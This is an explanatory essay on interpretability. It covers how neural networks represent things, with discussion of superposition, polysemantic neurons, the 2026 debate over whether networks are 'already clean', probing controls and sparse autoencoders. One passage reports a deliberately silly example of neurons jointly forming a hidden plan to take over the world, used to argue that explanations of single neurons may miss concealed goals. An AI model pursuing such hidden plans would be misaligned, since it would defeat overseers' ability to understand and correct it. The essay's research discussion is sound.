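# Distributed Neural Representations: Why They Are Hard to Interpret, and Whether to Look for Them at All

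## What it means for a network to represent something

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and often nobody can tell how the resulting system does its task so well. Researchers disagree about what to look for inside it. Some look for states that stand for things in the world, such as dogs, edges or the mood of a sentence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the existence of such "features" a core working assumption of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal mechanisms. Others think this is the wrong search. Peschl and Riegler (1999), in *Does Representation Need Reality?*, argue that we should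 expect stand-ins for outside things to be hard to find, and that research should look for the mechanisms that generate adequate behaviour.

Both camps talk about representation, and a good part of the quarrel depends on how much the word demands.

### Vehicle, content and four expectations

The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses a map to distinguish two things that the word "representation" covers. The lines on the paper are the vehicle, the physical thing that represents. The territory is the content, what the vehicle represents. The two have quite different properties; for example, the line that represents a river is dry and a millimetre wide. In a network, the vehicle might be the output of one unit or a pattern of outputs across a thousand units, and the content might be *dog* or *curve*.

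Interpretability researchers often use "feature" both for what a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it, which blurs two questions, as Williams and colleagues complain. Careful tests of behaviour could show whether a network represents dogs or only fluffy things without showing which part of the network represents them.

In the traditional sense, an internal state must meet four conditions to count as a representation, and people expect the same of a map. It must stand for something in particular, as a blue line on a map stands for the Danube and not for rivers in general. It must keep standing for the same thing over time. It must be usable when that thing is absent, as a map is when a walker plans a route at home. And it must be able to be wrong, as a map is when it shows a bridge that a flood has washed away.

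The first expectation is hard to meet because a state that correlates with one thing correlates with many. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture, and correlation alone doesn't rule out any of the three. Many neuroscientists accept correlation anyway. According to *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020), they generally use the word "representation" for any systematic relationship between neural activity and features of the world, which is a much weaker standard than the one set by the map.

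Peschl and Riegler single out the expectation of stability. On the classical view, as they describe it, any state within the system refers to some state of affairs "in a more or less stable manner". They call this referential representation, and they think people should stop looking for it.

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argue that a state is a representation only if it can stand for a thing that is not currently causing it. Remembering, imagining and predicting all need such states. Smoke, for example, indicates fire but does not represent it in any meaningful way. They use a row of falling dominoes to argue that indicating one thing and causing another is not enough either. The second tile's fall indicates that the first fell, and it knocks over the third. But the second tile alone explains why the third fell, so calling it a representation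 of the first adds nothing to the explanation.

The same loosening allows a state to be wrong, as when a piece of rope triggers the state for *snake*. But if snakes and ropes both trigger it, one could equally say that it represents *snake or rope* and was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as something any theory of representation has to answer. One common reply is that the state's function is to detect snakes, because detecting snakes made it useful in the past, so responding to a rope is a mistake.

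Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reject that reply because the past is not inside the system and cannot do anything there. They require that the system itself be able to detect that it was wrong. By this test, they argue, feed-forward networks (in which signals run once from input to output) do not represent at all. Suppose such a network classifies faces by age and labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old". Judged only by the information available to the network, the label is not a mistake, because the wrinkles were there.

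This seems too strict for most purposes. An engineer who built the classifier to estimate age has good reason to call that output an error, and wants to know which internal state was wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a less strict view. It describes an imagined network that judges whether two shapes are the same and follows the right procedure on nearly every input. On the few inputs where its internal state for "same" appears although the shapes differ, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents them, and the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label. On this view, however, the standard of correctness comes from the task or the training history, and someone has to choose how to describe those.

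### How a network computes, and what training asks of it

Take a small network that gets a few measurements of an animal and has to name it. The measurements set the input units. Above them sits a hidden layer, so called because it is neither input nor output. Each hidden unit *j* multiplies every incoming number *yᵢ* by the weight *wⱼᵢ* on that connection, adds the products together with a constant *bⱼ*, and puts the total through a nonlinear function:

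xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + bⱼ

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The second line squashes the total into the range between 0 and 1, giving the unit's activation, *yⱼ*. Other curves also work, but some curve is necessary because any stack of layers would otherwise reduce to a single weighted sum. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The output layer repeats the procedure on the hidden activations, and its most active unit determines the name the network outputs.

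Training starts from small random weights. For each example it compares the outputs *y* with the desired outputs *d* and computes a loss, L = ½ Σ (y − d)². Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Backpropagation computes all these rates efficiently, starting at the output and working backwards. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it famous.

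Suppose the unit for "dog" gives 0.7 where it should give 1. The loss changes with that output at the rate 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The squashing curve has slope 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 there, so the loss changes with the unit's total input at the rate −0.3 × 0.21 = −0.063. A hidden unit with activation 0.6 feeds "dog" through a weight of 2. The rate for that weight is −0.063 × 0.6, about −0.038, so with η = 0.5 the weight rises from 2 to about 2.02. The rate for the hidden unit's activation is −0.063 × 2 = −0.126. If the hidden unit also feeds "cat" and "wolf", the rate for its activation is the sum of the contributions from all three.

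That sum is the only information training supplies about this hidden unit on this example. It indicates that slightly more activation here would have reduced the error, and it contains nothing about fur, barking or tails. The desired values *d* exist only for the output layer. Rumelhart and colleagues write that the task does not specify the desired states of hidden units, then describe the learning procedure as deciding what those units should represent. This description is already an interpretation, since the equations only measure error in the outputs.

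Sometimes the interpretation fits very well. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two identically shaped family trees, one English and one Italian, of twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to produce the relative. The input had a separate unit for every person, so nothing in it marked nationality or age. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian, another coded the generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. The network also gave correct answers for the four facts left out of training.

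So hidden units can learn to match sensible categories that nobody specified. But the domain was tiny and very regular, the test covered only four facts, and the researchers knew the categories before they looked at the weights. They had also made the weights shrink slightly at every step to make them easier to interpret.

### One unit per thing, or a pattern over many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter from the same year, gave the standard account of the two ways a network might code a set of items. In a local scheme each item has its own unit. In a distributed scheme each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Four animals are enough to show the difference:

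| Animal | Local code, four units | Distributed code A, two units | Distributed code B, two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| Lion | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 1 |
| Wolf | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 |

The local code is easy to read. Code A needs half the units and is still readable, because the first unit means "dog family" and the second means "wild". Code B swaps the patterns for the lion and the wolf, so the first unit is now active for dogs and lions, a group we have no word for. Membership of the dog family can still be recovered, because it holds whenever exactly one of the two units is active, but no weighted sum with a threshold can detect that condition.

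An output layer can name all four animals from either code, because a weighted sum with a threshold can always separate one corner of a square from the other three. If the network is trained only to name the animals, its loss therefore doesn't favor the readable code over the other. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) similarly distinguishes codes that compose independent features, as A does, from codes that use superposition, which packs more features into a layer than it has units.

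One advantage of distributed representations is that they help a network generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too, without any extra mechanism. In a local scheme, with one unit per animal, the gorilla unit's weights would stay the same.

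Another reason is precision. Suppose each unit responds to a dot anywhere within a circular zone, and the zones overlap. Larger zones make each unit vaguer, but a moving dot then crosses more zone boundaries, so the set of active units changes more often and fixes the position more exactly. Hinton and colleagues show that with *n* units and zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1). Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore multiplies accuracy by 32. The method fails when many things are in the same region at once. The large zones that help make the whole code precise also make the network harder to interpret unit by unit, because each unit's activity narrows down the dot's position less.

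Removing units from a network also shows the difference between local and distributed representations. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. There were enough units to give each word its own, but the network learned to use each unit for many words, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas in a local code it would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

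### Activations, weights and two ways of testing

"The network represents dogs" can mean that a certain pattern of activation occurs while the network processes a picture of a dog. It can also mean that the network has lasting knowledge of dogs, which remains when it processes a picture of a teapot. This knowledge must be stored in the weights, which stay fixed while the trained network runs, because activations last only as long as the computation that needs them.

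In a distributed memory, each connection helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has its own location in the weights. Hinton and colleagues write that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere"; the connections allow the network to re-create them. To test how far this sharing goes, they added noise to every connection of the middle layer in the word network, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Then they retrained it with a few words left out. This also repaired the weights for the omitted words, whose error rate fell substantially even though the random meanings gave them nothing in common with the rest.

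The four expectations apply differently to weights and activation patterns. Weights persist from one input to the next, but in a distributed network a single weight doesn't represent anything in particular. An activation pattern may well do so, but it disappears at the next input, so its stability has to mean that the same pattern returns whenever a dog appears in the input. Peschl and Riegler attribute what they call "truly distributed" representation mainly to the weight configurations that backpropagation and similar rules produce, while their argument against stable reference is about the passing activation patterns.

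To find out what an activation pattern stands for, researchers mostly rely on two tools. One is the probe, a small model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that later layers could use, but, as Baker and colleagues stress, it cannot show that the network does use it. A probe can even find a category that nothing in the code corresponds to. Olah gives the example of a code with one unit for each combination of colour and shape, from which a probe can read "red". Similarly, a probe could read "dog family" from the local animal code above by adding the dog unit to the wolf unit.

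An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal state, made to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers may silence a unit, copy in activations from a different input, or push the activations along some direction. If the output shifts, the network was using that state, which a probe cannot establish. The result still does not fully settle what the state represents, because a state that drives the answer "dog" may represent dogs, fur, or the lawns that often appear in photos of dogs.

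## Whether single units and weights stand for single things

A network's lasting knowledge is in its weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that some networks nonetheless have no particular part that stores a given fact, such as that dogs have fur.

### Two networks that differ by one fact

Ramsey and colleagues targeted folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They describe it as treating beliefs as separate items. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also act separately. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. He concludes that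 the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which of the two beliefs led him to that conclusion.

To show how a memory could lack separate items, they built Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The inputs code a short sentence in binary, with eight digits for the animal and eight for what it has. They used backpropagation to train the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. They then trained Network B in the same way, but added one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs".

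In an older kind of model, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, the extra fact about fish and eggs would add one node and its links and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Networks A and B differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to any separate item for that fact.

The input codes make it possible to count how much the stored facts share. Network A has 73 weights and biases (the constants that each unit adds). Weights on an input of 0 contribute nothing, so "Dogs have fur" uses 41 of the 73, and 33 of those 41 also help produce the answer for "Cats have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that in a network like this, it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact about dogs played a part in a particular answer. They also conclude that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once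 thought burning things gave off. They take no position on whether human memory works like that.

Comparing the two sets of weights proves less than it seems to. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output the same. So does reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it, provided we then correct the output unit's bias, because the squashing curve is symmetrical. Four hidden units allow 24 orderings and 16 choices of sign, so 384 sets of weights compute exactly the same outputs as Network A. A second training run from different random starting weights could also easily end at yet another solution. A and B might therefore differ throughout even if B kept its fact about fish eggs in one place, so the overlap within a single network is better evidence.

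Ramsey and colleagues answered several objections in advance, including the objection that a network does store items separately but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the addresses can delete that sentence without changing the others. They concede that a network might have a hidden scheme of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to the critics to show that one is likely.

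Another proposal identifies the belief with a pattern of activation. "Dogs have fur" sets the four hidden units of Network A to 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12, and every other proposition has its own pattern. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reply that the pattern disappears when the network gets its next input, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A critic can then identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But all the dispositions depend on the same weights, so, unlike Clouseau's beliefs, one can't be at work while another is idle.

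Other philosophers attacked the inference from networks to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that tables exist even though quantum physics doesn't support our ordinary picture of solid objects. Bogdan (2015) sees everyday talk of beliefs as a social practice of using and sharing information about other people, and denies that it commits us to any particular design of the mind. Both replies seem plausible, but neither is much use to someone who has to work with the network, such as an engineer who wants to remove "Fish have eggs" from Network B and has no single weight to delete.

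### Why the choice of units can be arbitrary

Hidden units seem more likely than weights to stand for single things, since some units in the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues matched sensible categories. But in one kind of layer the units are arbitrary, and a short derivation shows why.

Take a layer with no squashing curve. A matrix A turns the input x into the hidden activations h, and a matrix B turns those into the output y:

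h = Ax

y = Bh

Let Q be any invertible matrix, that is, any way of mixing the hidden units that a later step can undo. Replace A by QA and B by BQ⁻¹. The new activations and outputs are:

h′ = QAx = Qh

y′ = BQ⁻¹QAx = BAx = y

In general, every hidden unit has changed, but the outputs are the same. Since the loss depends only on the outputs, it is the same for the old and new units.

For example, in the readable animal code from the previous section, the first unit meant "dog family" and the second meant "wild". Suppose Q replaces the two units with their sum and difference. The cat stays at (0, 0), the dog moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the lion from (0, 1) to (1, −1), and the wolf from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Neither new unit has a simple name, but half their sum still gives "dog family", which is now a direction in activation space instead of an axis. This is one reason researchers often look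 for directions rather than units.

A nonlinear curve takes most of this freedom away. If each unit passes its total through a curve f, then mixing the units before the curve must have the same effect as mixing them after it, or the outputs will change. In symbols, f(Qz) must equal Qf(z). ReLU, a common curve, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the totals are (1, −1) and the mixing takes their sum and difference, applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which mixes to (1, 1). Mixing first gives (0, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the next layer would get different numbers. With ReLU, the only changes that satisfy the equation are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number.

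So where a curve acts on each unit separately, the units have a special role in the computation, and it makes sense to study them one by one. But a unit may still have more than one meaning. In the second animal code in the previous section, one unit was active for both dogs and lions, and a network could use that code perfectly well.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain both kinds of place. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a long vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. No nonlinear function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. We can therefore apply a rotation Q to the whole stream, by replacing every writing matrix W with QW and every reading matrix R with RQ⁻¹, and the model will produce the same text.

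The freedom isn't quite complete, because layers usually normalise the stream by its length before they read it, so Q has to preserve length, as rotations and reflections do. Common training algorithms also adjust the step size for each weight separately, which can leave some preference for individual coordinates. Still, there is little reason to expect any given coordinate of the stream to stand for anything. Neurons in a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are more likely to, because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input.

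### Storing more features than there are units

Superposition fits more features into a layer, whereas changing the basis only mixes them together. Under the definition in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, features in superposition are sparse (absent from most inputs) and have nearly perpendicular directions.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. Give the features three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

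v₁ = (1, 0)

v₂ = (−½, √3/2)

v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To store a set of features, the network adds up their directions. To read feature *i* back, it takes the dot product of vᵢ with the stored vector and applies ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others, which gives these results:

| Features present | Stored vector | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
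|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference. Two that occur together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out completely. The error therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each is present half the time, this happens in half of all inputs, which makes the scheme useless.

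The first unit has the value 1 for the first feature and −½ for each of the other two. The second unit is positive for the second feature and negative for the third. Neither stands for a single feature. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and superposition unavoidably produces such units. Superposition also causes much less interference between features in large layers. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√n, which is only 1/64 in a layer of 4,096 units. Such a layer has room for many more than 4,096 directions, any two of which barely interfere with each other.

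However, polysemantic units do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, points out that there may be a readable basis of features that isn't the basis of units. The sum-and-difference animal code is an example, with two features, two units and no crowding. The same post adds that a network might code features nonlinearly, or build its representations by composition without having features at all.

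These explanations call for different remedies. If each unit carries several features, one has to separate them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, and extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the early layers of a well-studied image classifier. Individual neurons in those layers were already known to detect curves, but the set had gaps. Gorton found curve detectors that filled them, and also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

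If the architecture makes neurons hard to interpret, researchers can change it. The forum summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that when researchers at Anthropic gave a language model a different activation function, the share of MLP neurons that a person could quickly make sense of rose from 35% to 60%. The summary also warns that the change may have hidden other features more deeply and so made the remaining neurons harder to interpret.

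### The same picture from two networks

Training can also produce messy representations when there is no obvious shortage of units. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so a researcher can see what the unit does by viewing its values as a picture.

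Kumar and colleagues took some of their networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They then trained other networks to produce the same pictures using gradient descent, the usual training method. Both kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures of a skull, but their hidden units and weights differed. The bred network's hidden units showed orderly parts and symmetries of the skull, and changing one weight opened and closed its mouth. The hidden units in the trained network looked like patchwork, and changing single weights distorted the skull without producing a meaningful change like the mouth opening.

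They call the second condition a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity in several unconnected pieces, as if it had learned the left and right halves of a face separately, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. A weight can thus stand for something as specific as an open mouth, but whether any weight does depends on how the network was produced, even when the output is the same.

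How far this extends is unclear. Training a network on a single picture puts little pressure on it to develop reusable parts, whereas Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing among variations, which favoured networks that varied in sensible ways. Unlike a network trained on one picture, large models learn from enormous and varied data. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the result extends to large models, but the skulls alone can't establish this.

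### The dispute over "already clean" networks

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier Gorton studied, that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (published 15 October 2026, revised 30 October) that he and others misread the evidence.

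He looked at the cat and car pictures again for a single shared feature and proposed a V shape. The neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it and a dobermann's face doesn't. These further cases make the new reading convincing, because a label invented just to cover cats and cars probably wouldn't also fit flames and exclude a dobermann.

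Cammarata also revisited the circuit that had introduced superposition to many researchers. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network stored the car signal there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

His best evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He estimates that 99–100% are in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron where a larger version has several for different kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of neurons, the small versions should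 have been full of arbitrary mixtures instead. This is a real test of the two explanations, though it relies on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

His evidence from language models is rougher. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately as a "pole". From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

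Weak tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding words. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi, Cammarata describes another neuron, which fired on "pr", on encoded strings from web addresses, and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there as well.

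### What the percentages measure

GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of them. The Hindustan Times article reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample is large enough, since chance alone would move that figure by only about four percentage points either way.

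The two numbers measure different things, though. In 2023 one model wrote an explanation of each neuron, another used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activations, and the researchers compared the simulation with the real values. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test, because a short description may not predict how strongly the neuron fires on each word. The tools have also improved since then, and the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from an easier standard. Comparing 1.7% with 90% is even worse, because the model also changes from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B and the unit changes from whole neurons to poles. Mowshowitz, who admires the work, also complains that the jump is not like for like.

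Nanda thought the essay interesting but, as IBTimes UK reports, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. One can describe the "do it yourself" neuron as a single concept with offshoots or as three things with a shared history, and a loose enough description will unify almost anything. This is close to the disjunction problem of the snake and the rope.

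Cammarata partly grants this. In a footnote, he says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as one thing. The Trump neuron also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. He thinks why things share a neuron matters much more than the exact percentage. That is a good reply to concerns about superposition, since these things are related rather than packed together arbitrarily. It is less useful to someone who sees the neuron fire and wants to know which of its related meanings is present.

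Nanda also worries about completeness, because understanding some of what a neuron does is no guarantee that nothing else is going on. In the newspaper's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even an accurate list of what each neuron means on its own would not reveal the plan.

### Tests that do not rely on labels alone

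The companion paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts", on each token. Silencing the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on a small set of strong activations, which are also the ones that people find easiest to describe.

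They then tested whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, and passages on a neighbouring subject would be a harder test. In a more demanding test, they removed a neuron, used its description to simulate its activations token by token where it fires strongly, and inserted the simulated values in its place. This undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

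Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay. Their picture is that a neuron's important activations serve a few describable functions, "not that every neuron means one thing", and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They group a neuron's activations mainly by the other neurons that drive it and use its output, and treat similarity between the texts that activate it as secondary. This helps with Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because the grouping no longer depends only on whether a person can find a phrase that covers everything. But Cammarata is one of the authors and all of them work at Goodfire, so the paper is not an independent check on his claims.

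Earlier support came from outside the company. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so tracing how a model reaches an answer takes no more neurons than learned features. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, around a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This removes one argument for replacing neurons with learned features, although the neurons in a small set could still be polysemantic.

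Sparsity is also relative to model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model's neurons may well be easier to interpret individually, but a single prediction will still involve far more of them.

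Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions, and each of the model's 307,200 neurons writes to it along its own fixed direction, so there are 192 directions for every dimension. The neurons' outputs would therefore have to overlap, and later layers would have to work despite the interference. Cammarata's evidence is about what neurons respond to, so it doesn't count against this overlap.

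A neuron's output can also be simpler than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in the software John the Ripper and the Gospel's author, John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

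In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models store facts, as Ramsey and colleagues had. They found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, which fits the claim that no single part stores it. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, whereas the networks Ramsey and colleagues had in mind combined widely shared storage with hidden units that had no comfortable interpretation of their own. In these language models, it seems that a fact can depend on many neurons while most of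 them remain interpretable.

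## Why several readings can fit the same network

Whether a neuron has one meaning depends partly on who describes it, as the dispute over Cammarata's essay showed. Several methods are meant to remove some of that judgement by inferring from data what an internal state means. If such a method works, two runs on the same network should agree, and it should find little of interest in a network that has learned nothing. The most common methods have trouble meeting one or both requirements.

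### What a probe learns by itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the task on its own, using little more from the network than the identity of each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this.

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector. In the real task, the probe had to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They subtract the control-task accuracy from the real-task accuracy and call the difference selectivity.

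| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units also gets nearly all the random tags right, so its success with the real tags reveals little about ELMo. A harder task was to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version of this task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

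Control tasks can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. A linear probe identified parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read a word's identity more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

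The method assumes that random tags have nothing to do with the representation, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe prompts the language model for the tags instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies words well may help with any labelling of words, even a random one, so a high score on random tags isn't always due to the probe itself.

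Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) into another run would succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

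Selectivity also doesn't show whether the network uses the information a probe reads. Suppose a layer has two units and the next layer computes y = 3h₁ + 0h₂, so changing h₂ never changes the output. If h₂ is 1 for every outdoor photo and 0 for every indoor one, a very simple probe can still read "outdoors" perfectly, even though it can't memorise random labels.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

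Probes find only the properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The directions it learns are called features, and the full set of them is its dictionary. For an activation vector x, it computes:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E turns x into a long list of feature activations, f. The function σ sets most of these to zero and keeps the rest positive. The decoder matrix D holds the features' directions, and it adds up the active ones to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. The vectors b and c are constants that training also sets. Training minimises this loss:

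L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises activity, and in a common version it is the sum of the feature activations. λ sets the penalty's weight. A popular alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

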